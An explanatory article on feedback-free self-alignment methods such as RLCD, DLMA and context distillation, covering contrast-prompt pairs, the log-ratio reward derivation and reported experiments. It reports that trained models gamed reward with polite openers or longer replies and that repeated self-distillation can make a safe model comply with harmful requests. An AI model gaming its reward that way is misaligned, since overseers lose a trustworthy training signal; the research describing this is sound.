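# Where the information comes from in feedback-free self-alignment

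## What is feedback-free self-alignment, and what is puzzling about it?

Feedback-free self-alignment is a family of methods for training a language model to behave as its developers intend without any human or machine judging its answers. A developer writes a short description of the desired behavior, prompts the model once to follow it and once to go against it, and trains the model on the difference between the two answers. The description can be as short as "harmless response", with "harmful response" as its opposite. The methods cost little because the model produces the training answers itself. The puzzle is whether a model can learn anything about how it ought to behave from its own prompted answers, or whether the training only makes permanent what the prompt could already draw out of it.

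### Language models, prompts and weights

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

To get an answer, a program draws tokens from this distribution one at a time, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. The prompt is all the text before the response, made up of the user's question (the query) and any instructions the developer has put before it.

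The probabilities depend on the prompt and on the weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Developers can therefore change what a model does by changing the prompt, which works only as long as the new words are there, or by changing the weights, which has a lasting effect.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a model's weights until it gives high probability to each successive token in a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, with the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a treaty on new varieties of plants and the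 weekday on which 2009 began. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller and more deliberately chosen set of data.

Much of this fine-tuning works from preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, a chosen one and a rejected one. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, a network that gives every response a score r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

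P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. The scores are only a stand-in for what people want, however, and a model that chases them too hard ends up with responses that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π_ref:

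maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses from the model in training, π. It is zero when π matches the starting model, π_ref, and grows as the two diverge. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. The penalty is high if π favours a response that π_ref would almost never give, so the starting model shapes the result even when the scores come from somewhere else.

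### Three places to get the signal

This machinery leaves open who or what decides which of two responses is better. For years, human raters decided. Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgement by a strong model costs less than a cent. This difference led to the rise of AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model reads two responses together with some written principles and picks one. Anthropic's Constitutional AI gave the approach its name in 2022. Contrasting prompts remove the judging step as well. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that automatically treats the response to the positive prompt as the better one.

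| Source of the signal | How a response gets its label | What comes from outside the model | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | A person compares two responses | Every single judgement | Raters disagree and make slips |
| A model as judge | A model compares two responses in the light of principles | The principles, and the judge if it is a different model | The judge has steady biases, such as a taste for its own style |
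| The prompt itself | The response counts as good or bad according to the prompt that produced it | The wording of the prompts | The model did not do what the prompt asked, so the label is wrong |

In the strict sense, feedback-free self-alignment trains a model only on its own prompted outputs, with no human labels, outside judge or checker, so the whole training signal comes from the prompt. A contrast pair is two outputs for the same query, one produced under a positive prompt and one under a negative prompt. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) describes a variant that also uses the prompts to score responses, by comparing how probable the same response is under each prompt. Another variant, context distillation, drops the negative prompt and trains the model to behave without a prompt as it behaves with one. This is more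 generally called self-distillation, which *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) defines as training in which one model is both teacher and student. The teacher has extra text in its context, and the student has to match the teacher without that text.

The principle text describes the desired behavior and can range from two words to a long constitution. Even in the strictest version of feedback-free self-alignment, humans still supply this text, and somebody has to choose the queries.

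### How loosely people use the term

Many methods called "feedback-free" or "self" use more outside information than those names suggest. The clearest case is Self-Contrast, which *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents as needing no preference feedback. It starts from a model already fine-tuned on a set of target answers. For each query, the model writes 32 or 64 more answers, and a separate embedding model, which turns texts into vectors whose similarity can be measured, picks out those least similar to the target. The target becomes the chosen response, and the dissimilar answers become the rejected ones. The model is then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the weights directly from the pairs without a separate reward model.

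No one compares two answers during this procedure, but the target answers were selected by earlier comparisons. In the experiments with HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements on dialogues, the target was the response that human raters had chosen. In the experiments with Nectar, another collection, it was the top-ranked of seven responses. The chosen answer in every pair therefore reflects a judgement from outside the model, and the method replaces only the rejected answer.

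The rejected half of each pair is quite replaceable. With 16 self-generated negatives per approved answer, Liu and colleagues reached a win rate of 85 per cent on HH-RLHF, against 81 per cent for training on the original pairs and 40 per cent for the model before either. They argue that good answers to a query resemble each other while bad ones are bad in many different ways, so it helps to train on a variety of bad ones. But their theorem limits the benefit of adding negatives. If the contributions of rejected answers to the training direction have nine times the variance of those of approved answers, and the two are uncorrelated, then one approved answer with unlimited negatives gives about as accurate a direction as ten ordinary pairs. Improving on that requires more approved answers.

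Other methods also use outside information, but it is harder to notice. *ThinkSafe* (2026) instructs a model to refuse and has it write its own safe answers, but an external safety classifier decides which answers to keep, so the classifier's quality limits the quality of the result. The method also assumes that the model retains safety knowledge from earlier alignment training, which a base model has not had. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use no stored answers. Their teacher is a frozen copy of the model with a safety text in its context. But every training query is labeled harmful or benign, and the label determines which text the teacher sees. To choose the text for harmful queries, they also tested 30 candidates and counted how often each turned an unsafe answer into a safe one, which requires some way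 to tell safe answers from unsafe ones.

In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025), by contrast, one model produces everything, including the judgements, so the method is AI feedback with the model as its own judge. For one model, Gemma-2-9B-it, this gave a win rate of 74 per cent, compared with 53 per cent when GPT-4o, a stronger judge, supplied the preferences. The wider field uses "self" just as loosely. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) apply the word even to methods that use teacher models, verifiers or reward models, provided that the loop runs without people. That definition is sensible for a question about automation but too broad for a question about where information comes from, because a verifier or a reward model may carry exactly the information at issue.

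### The puzzle

Suppose all of this is removed, leaving only a base model, some queries and a pair of opposed prompts. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) poses a dilemma. If the model already had the information about what is harmful, why did it not avoid harm in the first place? If it lacked that information, how can its judgements teach it anything? The paper is about AI feedback, where the model judges in a separate step. With contrast pairs the dilemma is, if anything, sharper, because the model only writes answers and is then trained on them.

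Scott Alexander raised the same worry in *Constitutional AI* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He compared the procedure to perpetual motion, as if a model could write an ethics textbook and then learn ethics by reading it.

There is decent evidence that a model's own contrasts contain a signal, so the puzzle can't be dismissed on the grounds that the methods fail. In *Alignment, Simplified*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) asked base models to describe a helpful agent and a harmful one, and then to answer each query as each of them. They discarded pairs whose two answers were too similar in the model's internal representation. From the remaining pairs they computed directions inside the network, and they pushed the model's activations along these directions while it answered, without changing its weights. Across four models and four kinds of task, the edited model did better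 than the original in 87.5 per cent of cases, with an average net win rate of 7.2 points. Two comparable steering techniques, which took their directions from human preference data, improved on the original in 75 and 56 per cent of cases. GPT-4 judged the answers, and three of the four kinds of task were mathematics and coding, commonsense reasoning and writing, so the result concerns general quality at least as much as ethics.

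Alexander replies to his own objection by rejecting the first half of the dilemma. A model can write a good essay on why racism is bad and still give racist answers, because what it can say about ethics is separate from what drives its ordinary output. Training connects the two. Young similarly answers that pretraining has encoded values that ordinary generation leaves largely unused. If that is right, it is not puzzling that the model's conduct improves. But accepting this reply means giving up the other half of the claim, because on this account the textbook contains nothing that wasn't already in the model, and the model comes to act on its ethics without learning any.

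### Facts, skill and the standard

Part of the trouble is that "knowing what is harmful" can involve facts, skills and a standard for how to respond. For example, a user might ask, "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" It is a fact that bleach and ammonia give off a toxic gas when mixed. Writing a clear answer, or declining without insulting the person who asked, is a skill. Whether the model should answer fully, answer with a warning, send the person to a helpline or refuse depends on the standard. Two developers can want different responses even if their models have the same knowledge of chemistry and the same fluency. Pretraining text contains examples of all four responses.

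Normative information is whatever reduces uncertainty about which standard of conduct is intended, and it can be measured in bits. If the four policies are equally likely to be the intended one, the uncertainty is two bits, and a sentence such as "answer, with a warning" removes all of it. Learning more chemistry or practicing writing warnings would not reduce the uncertainty.

A model's skill can grow without outside labels. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (2026), a model attempts each problem several times. An attempt that agrees with the majority replaces the correct solution, and training corrects attempts on problems where the model is inconsistent. Averaged over five benchmarks, this did better than the same method with the true solutions. It works when the model's majority answers are reliable but the model still makes mistakes that training can correct. It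 also depends on the problems having right answers, which the vote can approach because the problem determines them regardless of what the model does.

Conduct has no such anchor. A majority vote among a base model's answers to the question about cleaning products would show which answer its training text makes most likely, and that may not be the answer the developer wants. Fu and colleagues also note that safety, unlike reasoning, has no privileged signal to serve as ground truth. The fact that self-training improves reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it can find the right standard for conduct.

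### Adding and moving

Comparing two versions of the same system shows whether training has added something. The prompted model is the unchanged model with the principle text in its context, while the trained model has new weights and runs without the text. If the trained model behaves like the prompted model on new queries, training has moved the effect of the text into the weights. That can be well worth doing, since the text no longer takes up room in every prompt, but it adds nothing. If the trained model does better, training has added something, though that doesn't settle whether the gain is in skill or in the standard.

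Comparing the two models tests for a gain of any kind. The test for normative information is whether the results of training would help a reader who already has the base model and the principle text narrow down what the developer meant. In the example with four policies, suppose the principle text says only "be responsible", which leaves all four open. Training on contrast pairs may well make the model settle on one, such as refusal. This tells the reader something about the developer only if the model would have settled on a different policy had the developer meant something else.

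A firm change in behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the model has found the intended standard. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that repeated rounds of self-distillation with a harmless cue, such as the single word "Excellent", can make a safe model comply with harmful requests, even though the cue contains no instruction to do so.

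## How do two contrasting prompts become a change in the weights?

RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) introduced contrast pairs to alignment research. Yang and colleagues tried it on LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion weights, for three separate goals: harmless replies in toxic conversations, helpful replies to ordinary questions, and good story outlines. Each goal had about 40,000 starting texts. The conversations came with human preference labels, which the researchers did not use in training.

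### From a query to a labeled pair

In RLCD, a query is a conversation that breaks off where the assistant should speak next. It ends with the word "Assistant" and a colon, and a base model continues the transcript. The program inserts a short description in parentheses before that last colon, for example "helpful, honest, inoffensive response" in the positive prompt and "unhelpful, dishonest, toxic response" in the negative one. The assistant's earlier turns carry the opposite description, which sharpens the contrast. The positive prompt therefore looks like the transcript of an assistant that has behaved badly so far and is about to behave well.

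For harmlessness, the researchers wrote 16 pairs of descriptions, and the program picks one pair at random for each conversation. Some pairs are near-exact opposites, such as "ethical and moral response" and "unethical and immoral response". Others are looser, such as "innocent response" and "prejudiced response". The researchers wrote only one pair for helpfulness and three for story outlines, one of which contrasts interesting twists with a very generic outline.

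Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing such prompts:

1. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative prompt to produce outputs with the desired attribute.
2. The two prompts should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible, so that the outputs differ in that attribute and in little else.

In experiments, even a small hint in the wording produced a clear contrast after training, so the second rule often deserves more attention than the first.

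The base model next writes one output under each prompt, and the program records the positive prompt's output as preferred. In one conversation, a user wanted to spread an insulting claim about somebody. Under the positive prompt, the model warned that the claim was probably false and could have serious consequences, while under the negative prompt it encouraged the user. When the model instead wrote two outputs under the plain prompt, both helped the user, so a judging step had little basis for preferring either.

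### From labeled pairs to new weights

The labeled pairs train a preference model, a reward model built from another copy of the same base model. Its score is the reward in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the weights in small, limited steps.

During this last stage, the model's input is a plain conversation, without any description in parentheses. The model writes a response, and the preference model scores it. PPO then changes the weights to make that response's tokens more probable in that context if the score is higher than expected, and less probable if it is lower. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Since the input contains neither description, the model can get a higher reward only by changing how it responds without one.

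The researchers also tuned without outside judges, choosing the strength of the penalty and the length of training by the average reward from RLCD's own preference model. Humans and GPT-4 compared the finished models and mostly preferred RLCD's outputs to those of competing methods. In a second version, the 7B model learned from pairs written by the larger LLaMA-30B, so that version isn't strictly feedback-free.

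### What the training aims at

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) derives exactly what this procedure would produce with unlimited data and perfect optimization. The result holds for any preference data in which one distribution supplies the preferred responses and another the rejected ones. Let P(o | p) be the base model's probability of output o under the plain prompt p, and let p₊ and p₋ be the positive and negative prompts.

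Suppose somebody shows you two outputs, a and b, without saying which prompt produced which. There are two possibilities: a came from p₊ and b from p₋, or the other way round. By Bayes' rule, the chance of the first is

P(a is the preferred one) = P(a | p₊) P(b | p₋) / [P(a | p₊) P(b | p₋) + P(b | p₊) P(a | p₋)]

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns this into a difference between two terms, one for each output:

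log odds = log [P(a | p₊) / P(a | p₋)] − log [P(b | p₊) / P(b | p₋)]

In the Bradley-Terry model the log odds are the difference between two scores, r(a) − r(b). The ideal score is therefore

r(o) = log [P(o | p₊) / P(o | p₋)] + C

where C may depend on the query but is the same for every output, so it cancels in any comparison. An output scores highly if the positive prompt makes it much more probable than the negative prompt does.

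The second half of the argument concerns reinforcement learning, which maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty, with the base model as the starting point. The solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) also builds on, is

π*(o) = P(o | p) × exp(r(o) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason is short. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into a constant minus β × KL(π ‖ π*), and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. With the ideal score filled in, the target of the whole procedure is

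π*(o) ∝ P(o | p) × [P(o | p₊) / P(o | p₋)]^(1/β)

Every term on the right is a probability that the base model assigns under the plain prompt or one of the two contrasting prompts. The only other quantity is β, which the developer sets.

Stephan and colleagues checked the result in a simulation with 100 possible actions and two overlapping distributions over them. They drew a hundred million pairs and fitted a reward with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the fitted reward matched the formula.

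The derivation assumes that the two outputs are independent given the query. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that this condition is sufficient for the log ratio to be the right score. They also warn that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit when the preferred response is an edited version of the rejected one. The method in *RLVF* makes its pairs this way, so the formula suits RLCD better than the method for which Stephan and colleagues derived it. RLCD satisfies the condition for any single pair of descriptions. Pooling all 16 pairs makes the outputs slightly dependent, because both come from the same randomly chosen pair, and the learned score is then the closest Bradley-Terry fit instead of the exact log ratio.

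### An example with three responses

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a query: a good one, a neutral one and a harmful one. The table shows invented probabilities under each prompt and the resulting targets.

| | Good | Neutral | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Positive prompt | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Negative prompt | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
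| Ratio, positive to negative | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ideal score (log of the ratio) | 1.61 | 0 | −1.61 |
| Target at β = 2 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Target at β = 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Target at β = 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Target at β = 1, labels swapped | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

At β = 1, the base probabilities times the ratios are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.06. Dividing each by their sum, 1.56, gives 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The trained model would give the good response more often than the base model does with the positive prompt.

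Rearranging the formula for β = 1 explains the overshoot:

π*(o) ∝ P(o | p₊) × [P(o | p) / P(o | p₋)]

The first factor is the prompted model. The second comes from the negative prompt and is above one for outputs that this prompt makes rarer. Here it doubles the weight of the good response and cuts that of the harmful one to 0.6. If the negative prompt had no effect on the base model, the second factor would be one everywhere and the target would be the prompted model, as in context distillation. Going beyond the positive prompt therefore requires no knowledge of a better response, because the calculation takes the shift that the negative prompt causes in the base model's outputs and applies it in the opposite direction.

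Swapping the labels inverts every ratio. The same base model and the same two prompts then produce a target that is harmful about three times out of four, and the mathematics does not determine which direction is right.

Individual labels can also be wrong without spoiling the result. In this example, the positive prompt produces the worse of the two outputs in 9 per cent of draws. But among pairs with one good and one harmful response, the good one gets the preferred label 25 times out of 26, as the gap of 3.22 between their scores implies. The ideal score depends on how often each label occurs, so with enough pairs it already accounts for the occasional wrong labels.

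Real training doesn't get as far as the formula suggests. Yang and colleagues tried penalties between 0.001 and 0.032, which by the formula would raise the ratio to a power between 31 and 1,000. In the three-response example, even β = 0.1 would leave almost only the good response. They stopped after 20 to 80 steps of 512 responses each, because longer training made the outputs worse. Stopping early probably limited the change in the model more than the penalty did, so the formula describes the direction of training better than its endpoint. The preference model was also trained on only one pair per conversation, so it had to generalize from pairs from other conversations.

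### How accurate are the labels?

Yang and colleagues use a toy model to compare labels from the prompt with labels from a judging model. They treat the desired attribute, such as harmlessness, as a single number. For any prompt, the outputs' values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and changing the prompt shifts only the mean. The judging model's score for each output is the true value plus an independent random error, also with a standard deviation of 1, and the output with the higher score is labeled as better.

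If both outputs come from the same prompt, the judge picks the better one 75 per cent of the time. But many such pairs are nearly tied. When the true values differ by at most 0.2, the judge is right only 52.8 per cent of the time, barely above chance.

Contrast pairs are labeled without a judge, and the label is correct whenever the positive prompt produces the better output. With the centers 3 points apart, this holds for 57.4 per cent of the near-ties. Although the label does not depend on the content of the outputs, the positive distribution lies well above the negative one, so even in a near-tie the positive output is more likely to be slightly ahead than slightly behind. Under the same assumptions, about 98 per cent of all contrast pairs would have correct labels.

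The gap for the real prompts was far below 3. As a check, the researchers trained a separate reward model on human preferences and counted how often it agreed with the labels.

| Who wrote the pairs, and for which goal | Labels from a judging model | Labels from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, harmlessness | 44% | 54% |
| LLaMA-7B, helpfulness | 56% | 68% |
| LLaMA-30B, harmlessness | 46% | 60% |
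| LLaMA-30B, helpfulness | 66% | 74% |

This measure is imperfect because the human raters worked from different instructions. Taken at face value, the last column corresponds to gaps of between 0.1 and 0.9 in the toy model. The assumed judge, at 75 per cent, would beat contrast pairs at any gap below about 0.95, and on near-ties at any gap below about 1.1. So contrast pairs came out ahead in practice because the real judge was much worse than assumed, not because the prompts pulled the outputs far apart. On harmlessness the judge did worse than chance, which random error alone cannot produce. Yang and colleagues suggest that when a small model is asked which output is "less harmful", the word "harmful" may lead it to pick the worse one.

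Pushing the two prompts further apart would make the labels more accurate, but Yang and colleagues note that the pairs would become too easy for the model to learn much from. Pukdee and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms. Wide gaps between scores are easier to learn, but a preference model also needs comparisons that link the whole range of responses. In their simulations, rejected responses that were far too easy or far too hard weakened those links, and weak links were associated with poor accuracy.

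### Computing the score directly

RLCD estimates the log ratio from samples, by way of a preference model. DLMA, the variant in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, calculates it directly from the model's own probabilities. It generates a contrast pair as RLCD does, and then scores the pair as follows:

R = log [P(a₁ | p₊) / P(a₁ | p₋)] − log [P(a₂ | p₊) / P(a₂ | p₋)]

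Here a₁ is the output of the positive prompt and a₂ is the output of the negative prompt. R is the same quantity as the difference between two ideal scores in RLCD. A positive R means the probabilities agree with the label, and a large positive R means they agree strongly.

One pair of answers shows why a score might help. The model was asked for the easiest way to make someone cry. Under the positive prompt, it suggested telling them that you never loved them, and under the negative prompt, it suggested cutting onions. RLCD would label the first answer as better. DLMA gave the pair a score of −6.0, compared with 50.2 for a pair in which one answer recommended a mental health professional and the other recommended public humiliation.

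DLMA trains with a modified form of direct preference optimization:

loss = −log σ(β × g − β₁ × R)

The quantity g is how much training has increased the log-probability gap between a₁ and a₂, compared with the starting model. With the paper's settings, β = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.2, the two terms balance when g is twice R, which is the gap that squaring the ratio would give. The loss continues to fall beyond that point. The score also determines how strongly a pair affects the weights. At the start of training, this effect is proportional to σ(0.2 × R), which is almost 1 for a score of 30 and about 0.23 for the onion pair. Limiting scores to between −40 and 40 keeps extreme ones from dominating.

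The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. These had already been fine-tuned on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers, so they weren't pure base models. GPT-4 compared the responses. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety-related queries, the 7B model trained with DLMA won 55 per cent of comparisons with its starting model and lost 8 per cent, with the rest tied. Against RLCD it won 43 per cent and lost 25. Against models trained on the dataset's human preferences, it won by 45 to 34 when they were trained with direct preference optimization, but by only 40 to 38 when they were trained with PPO. It also beat its starting model by 47 to 18 when that model was given the positive prompt, as one would expect if training shifts the model further than the prompt does.

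Most of the benefit came from generating the pairs with contrasting prompts. The full method beat a version without that step by 53 to 24, and beat one that lacked only the score by 30 to 17. Each further round of the procedure helped less. On the same queries, the second round beat the first by 33 to 23, and the third beat the second by 21 to 18.

The score works much better on some texts than on others. The next table shows how often different ways of choosing the better response matched human annotators' choices.

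| Method | On the model's own contrast pairs | On responses already in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Llama 2 7B which is better | 56.8% | 52.2% |
| Asking Llama 2 70B which is better | 66.2% | 62.3% |
| Log-ratio score from Llama 2 7B | 79.4% | 51.0% |
| Log-ratio score from Llama 2 13B | 80.4% | 53.6% |

The 7B model's score was more accurate on pairs of its own outputs than the verbal judgement of a model ten times its size, but it was useless on text from other sources. Part of the success could be circular, since the score is computed with the same prompts that produced the outputs and may just detect which prompt produced each one. But circularity can't be the whole explanation, because the score also tracked GPT-4's preferences when both outputs came from a single plain prompt. The paper's explanation for the difference between the model's own outputs and other text is that a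 model's outputs to one query are similar in most respects, whereas texts from elsewhere also differ in ways unrelated to harmlessness.

DLMA's theoretical justification assumes most of what it sets out to prove. It assumes that suitable prompts exist for which the probability that the next token improves an attribute equals the probability implied by the two prompts' probabilities for that token. If so, the log ratio measures the attribute. The paper concedes that this may be too strong. The derivation by Stephan and colleagues doesn't need this assumption because it shows only that training optimizes for the log ratio. It leaves open whether the log ratio has anything to do with harmlessness.

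### Differences nobody intended

The log ratio reflects every difference between the outputs of the two prompts. Suppose the neutral response in the three-response example comes in two versions, one that opens with an apology and one that doesn't. Under the plain prompt, the apologetic version has a probability of 0.2 and the other has 0.3. The positive prompt happens to encourage apologies, so the probabilities become 0.3 and 0.1, while under the negative prompt they are 0.1 and 0.3. The apologetic version now has a ratio of 3 and the other a ratio of one third, even though the apology makes the response no safer.

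At β = 1 the apologetic version rises to 0.34 and the plain one falls to 0.06. The share of neutral responses that contain an apology rises from 40 per cent before training to 86 per cent after it, which is more than the 75 per cent under the positive prompt. The apologetic version also takes probability from the good response, which reaches 0.57 instead of 0.64. Changing β doesn't help, because the exponent acts on both intended and accidental differences. At β = 0.5, 98 per cent of neutral responses would contain an apology.

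Something close to this happened in early trials of RLCD, where the model learned to open with "Thank you" or "Sorry" because this raised its reward, and the researchers removed many mentions of politeness from the prompts. Length may be another case. A model trained by context distillation wrote helpful replies averaging 34 tokens, compared with 79 for the base model and 118 for the RLCD model. If the distilled model's replies are roughly as long as the positive outputs it learned from, the RLCD model's replies were much longer than the positive examples in its own training data. Longer replies may be more helpful, as Yang and colleagues suppose, but the ratio would favor them even if they were not.

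Length also matters because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so its log ratio is a sum that each additional token can increase. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) trains models to rely on a supplied document, using a related score that compares the probability of an answer with and without that document. A model could inflate this score by repeating the document at length, and many of the small contributions from single tokens are noise, so the method adjusts for length and ignores contributions below a threshold.

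Even a perfectly clean contrast can leave out a quality that matters. In a further RLCD experiment, the descriptions covered only harmlessness and closely related qualities, not helpfulness. The trained model often gave replies that had nothing to do with the conversation. Irrelevant replies are rarely harmful, so only the base model's preference for relevant text discouraged them.

Longer prompts have the opposite problem of putting too many qualities into one contrast. The positive prompt in *Icon²* (2025) asks for responses that are truthful, harmless, interesting, agreeable and specific, among other things, while the negative prompt lists contrary qualities such as "boring" and "offensive". The log ratio combines all of these into one number. The base model's sensitivity to each word, rather than a deliberate choice, then determines how much agreeableness counts relative to truthfulness.

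Some evidence suggests that breaking the second rule doesn't always harm the results. DLMA also tested a long positive prompt with ten rules of conduct against a short negative one that only asked for helpful and detailed answers. The prompts differ greatly in length and content, yet their effects were similar to those of the short descriptions. This is reassuring about harmlessness on those models, but comparing overall results might not reveal a change in style.

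Later work has applied the same ratio to single tokens and to different contrasts. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the two prompts differ only in how much reasoning they ask for, so the ratio separates concise from exhaustive reasoning. *SIPO* (2026) uses the same template for both prompts but puts a correct answer in one and an incorrect answer in the other. The method is therefore not feedback-free, because it needs outside information about which answer is correct. *RLCSD* (2026) found that contrasting with a single incorrect solution is unstable, because solutions can be wrong in many different ways, so it combines several. The negative prompt does not have to describe bad behavior. In *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (2026), Nam, Li and Jaques take the rejected response from a random, unrelated prompt. The formula is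 nearly the same in each case, and the choice of prompts determines what the model learns to prefer.

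## Does the trained model do more than the prompted model?

The formula for contrast pairs sets a target beyond the prompted model, but the trained model could do "more" in several senses. Suppose a developer wants a model to be careful about household chemicals. After training, the model may warn users more often or more firmly than it did when prompted. It may keep warning them when the prompt is gone, or when a user tells it to stop. Or it may catch a dangerous mixture in a question that the prompted model treated as harmless. Training could produce the first two changes just by altering how readily the model uses what it already has. The third would be better evidence that training has added something, because the model would be drawing a finer distinction.

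### Training towards the prompted model

Context distillation is the obvious place to start, because its objective makes the prompted model itself the target. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, write it as

minimize: KL(π₀(· | q, c) ‖ π(· | q))

where q is the query, c is the context, π₀ is the unchanged model and π is the model in training. Perfect training would make the two match, and any comparison between them would end in a tie.

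The same holds for each token. Kara and Ersoy (2026) explain in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* that the training signal for a token in self-distillation is the log of its probability with the context minus the log of its probability without it. Once the student matches a frozen teacher, the signal is zero. But the score for a contrast pair compares two prompts on the starting model, so it doesn't change during training, and only the KL penalty or early stopping limits how far training moves the model.

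Early forms of context distillation trained the student on answers that the teacher had written. At run time, however, the student has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes, which the teacher's answers never covered. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, address this with a method called OPCD. The student answers without the context. A frozen copy of the model, which has the context, then assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at each position in the student's answer. Training minimizes

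average over y from π(· | x) of: (1/|y|) × Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y before t) ‖ π₀(· | c, x, y before t))

where x is the query, y is the student's answer, |y| is its length and t is a position in it. Student and teacher have swapped places inside the KL, so the heaviest penalties fall on tokens to which the student gives a high probability and the teacher a low one.

Ye and colleagues tried this with two system prompts, one for multiple-choice medical questions and one for deciding whether a statement violates safety standards. An earlier project had optimized both prompts for such tasks, so the prompts already contained outside information about what makes a good answer. The next table gives accuracy on 500 test questions per task.

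| Task and model | No prompt | Prompted model | Context distillation | OPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

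Both kinds of distillation beat the prompted model in all six cases, by 2 to 14 points. This is odd because distillation trains the student to match the prompted model, so a perfect student would only tie with it. A student that scores higher has failed to match its teacher in a way that happens to improve accuracy.

Ye and colleagues explain a similar result in their other experiments by saying that the student gets an additional signal from training questions the original model never saw. But the training objective uses no correct answers, so the questions can only help through the teacher's responses to them. Perhaps the prompted model's mistakes are partly random, and a student trained on thousands of its predictions learns the regular part of its behavior more easily than the random mistakes. Some of the gain may also have little to do with judgement. Without a prompt, Llama 3.2 3B was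 right only 30.7 per cent of the time on what is basically a yes-or-no question. Guessing would do better, so many of its failures were probably answers in an unusable form, which training may fix more reliably than a prompt does.

In the other experiments the model wrote the context itself. Qwen3-8B solved up to 30 mathematics problems and noted down general lessons from its solutions, without being told which solutions were right. With such notes in its context, accuracy on new problems rose from 75.0 to 77.6 per cent, and OPCD raised it to 79.7. In Frozen Lake, a small text game about crossing a grid with holes in it, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B went from 6.3 per cent to 20.2 with notes and 26.5 with OPCD. These margins over the prompted model should be discounted, because Ye and colleagues saved a version of the student every two training steps and reported the one with the highest test accuracy.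 The prompted model had no such selection, and with 128 test games, chance alone moves a Frozen Lake score by about four points.

Documents give the opposite result. Zheng and colleagues distilled single passages into adapters (small sets of extra weights), then tested the model with questions about them. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the right answer) of 22 without the passage, 85 with it and 57 after distillation with the right adapter in use. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 10, 58 and 50. They treat the prompted model as an upper bound, and neither distilled model exceeded it. Part of the loss comes from their design, in which the adapter is active only while the model writes its answer, not while it reads the question. The content probably matters too, because a passage holds many separate facts that must each be transferred,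 whereas a system prompt about safety shifts one general habit that every training query exercises.

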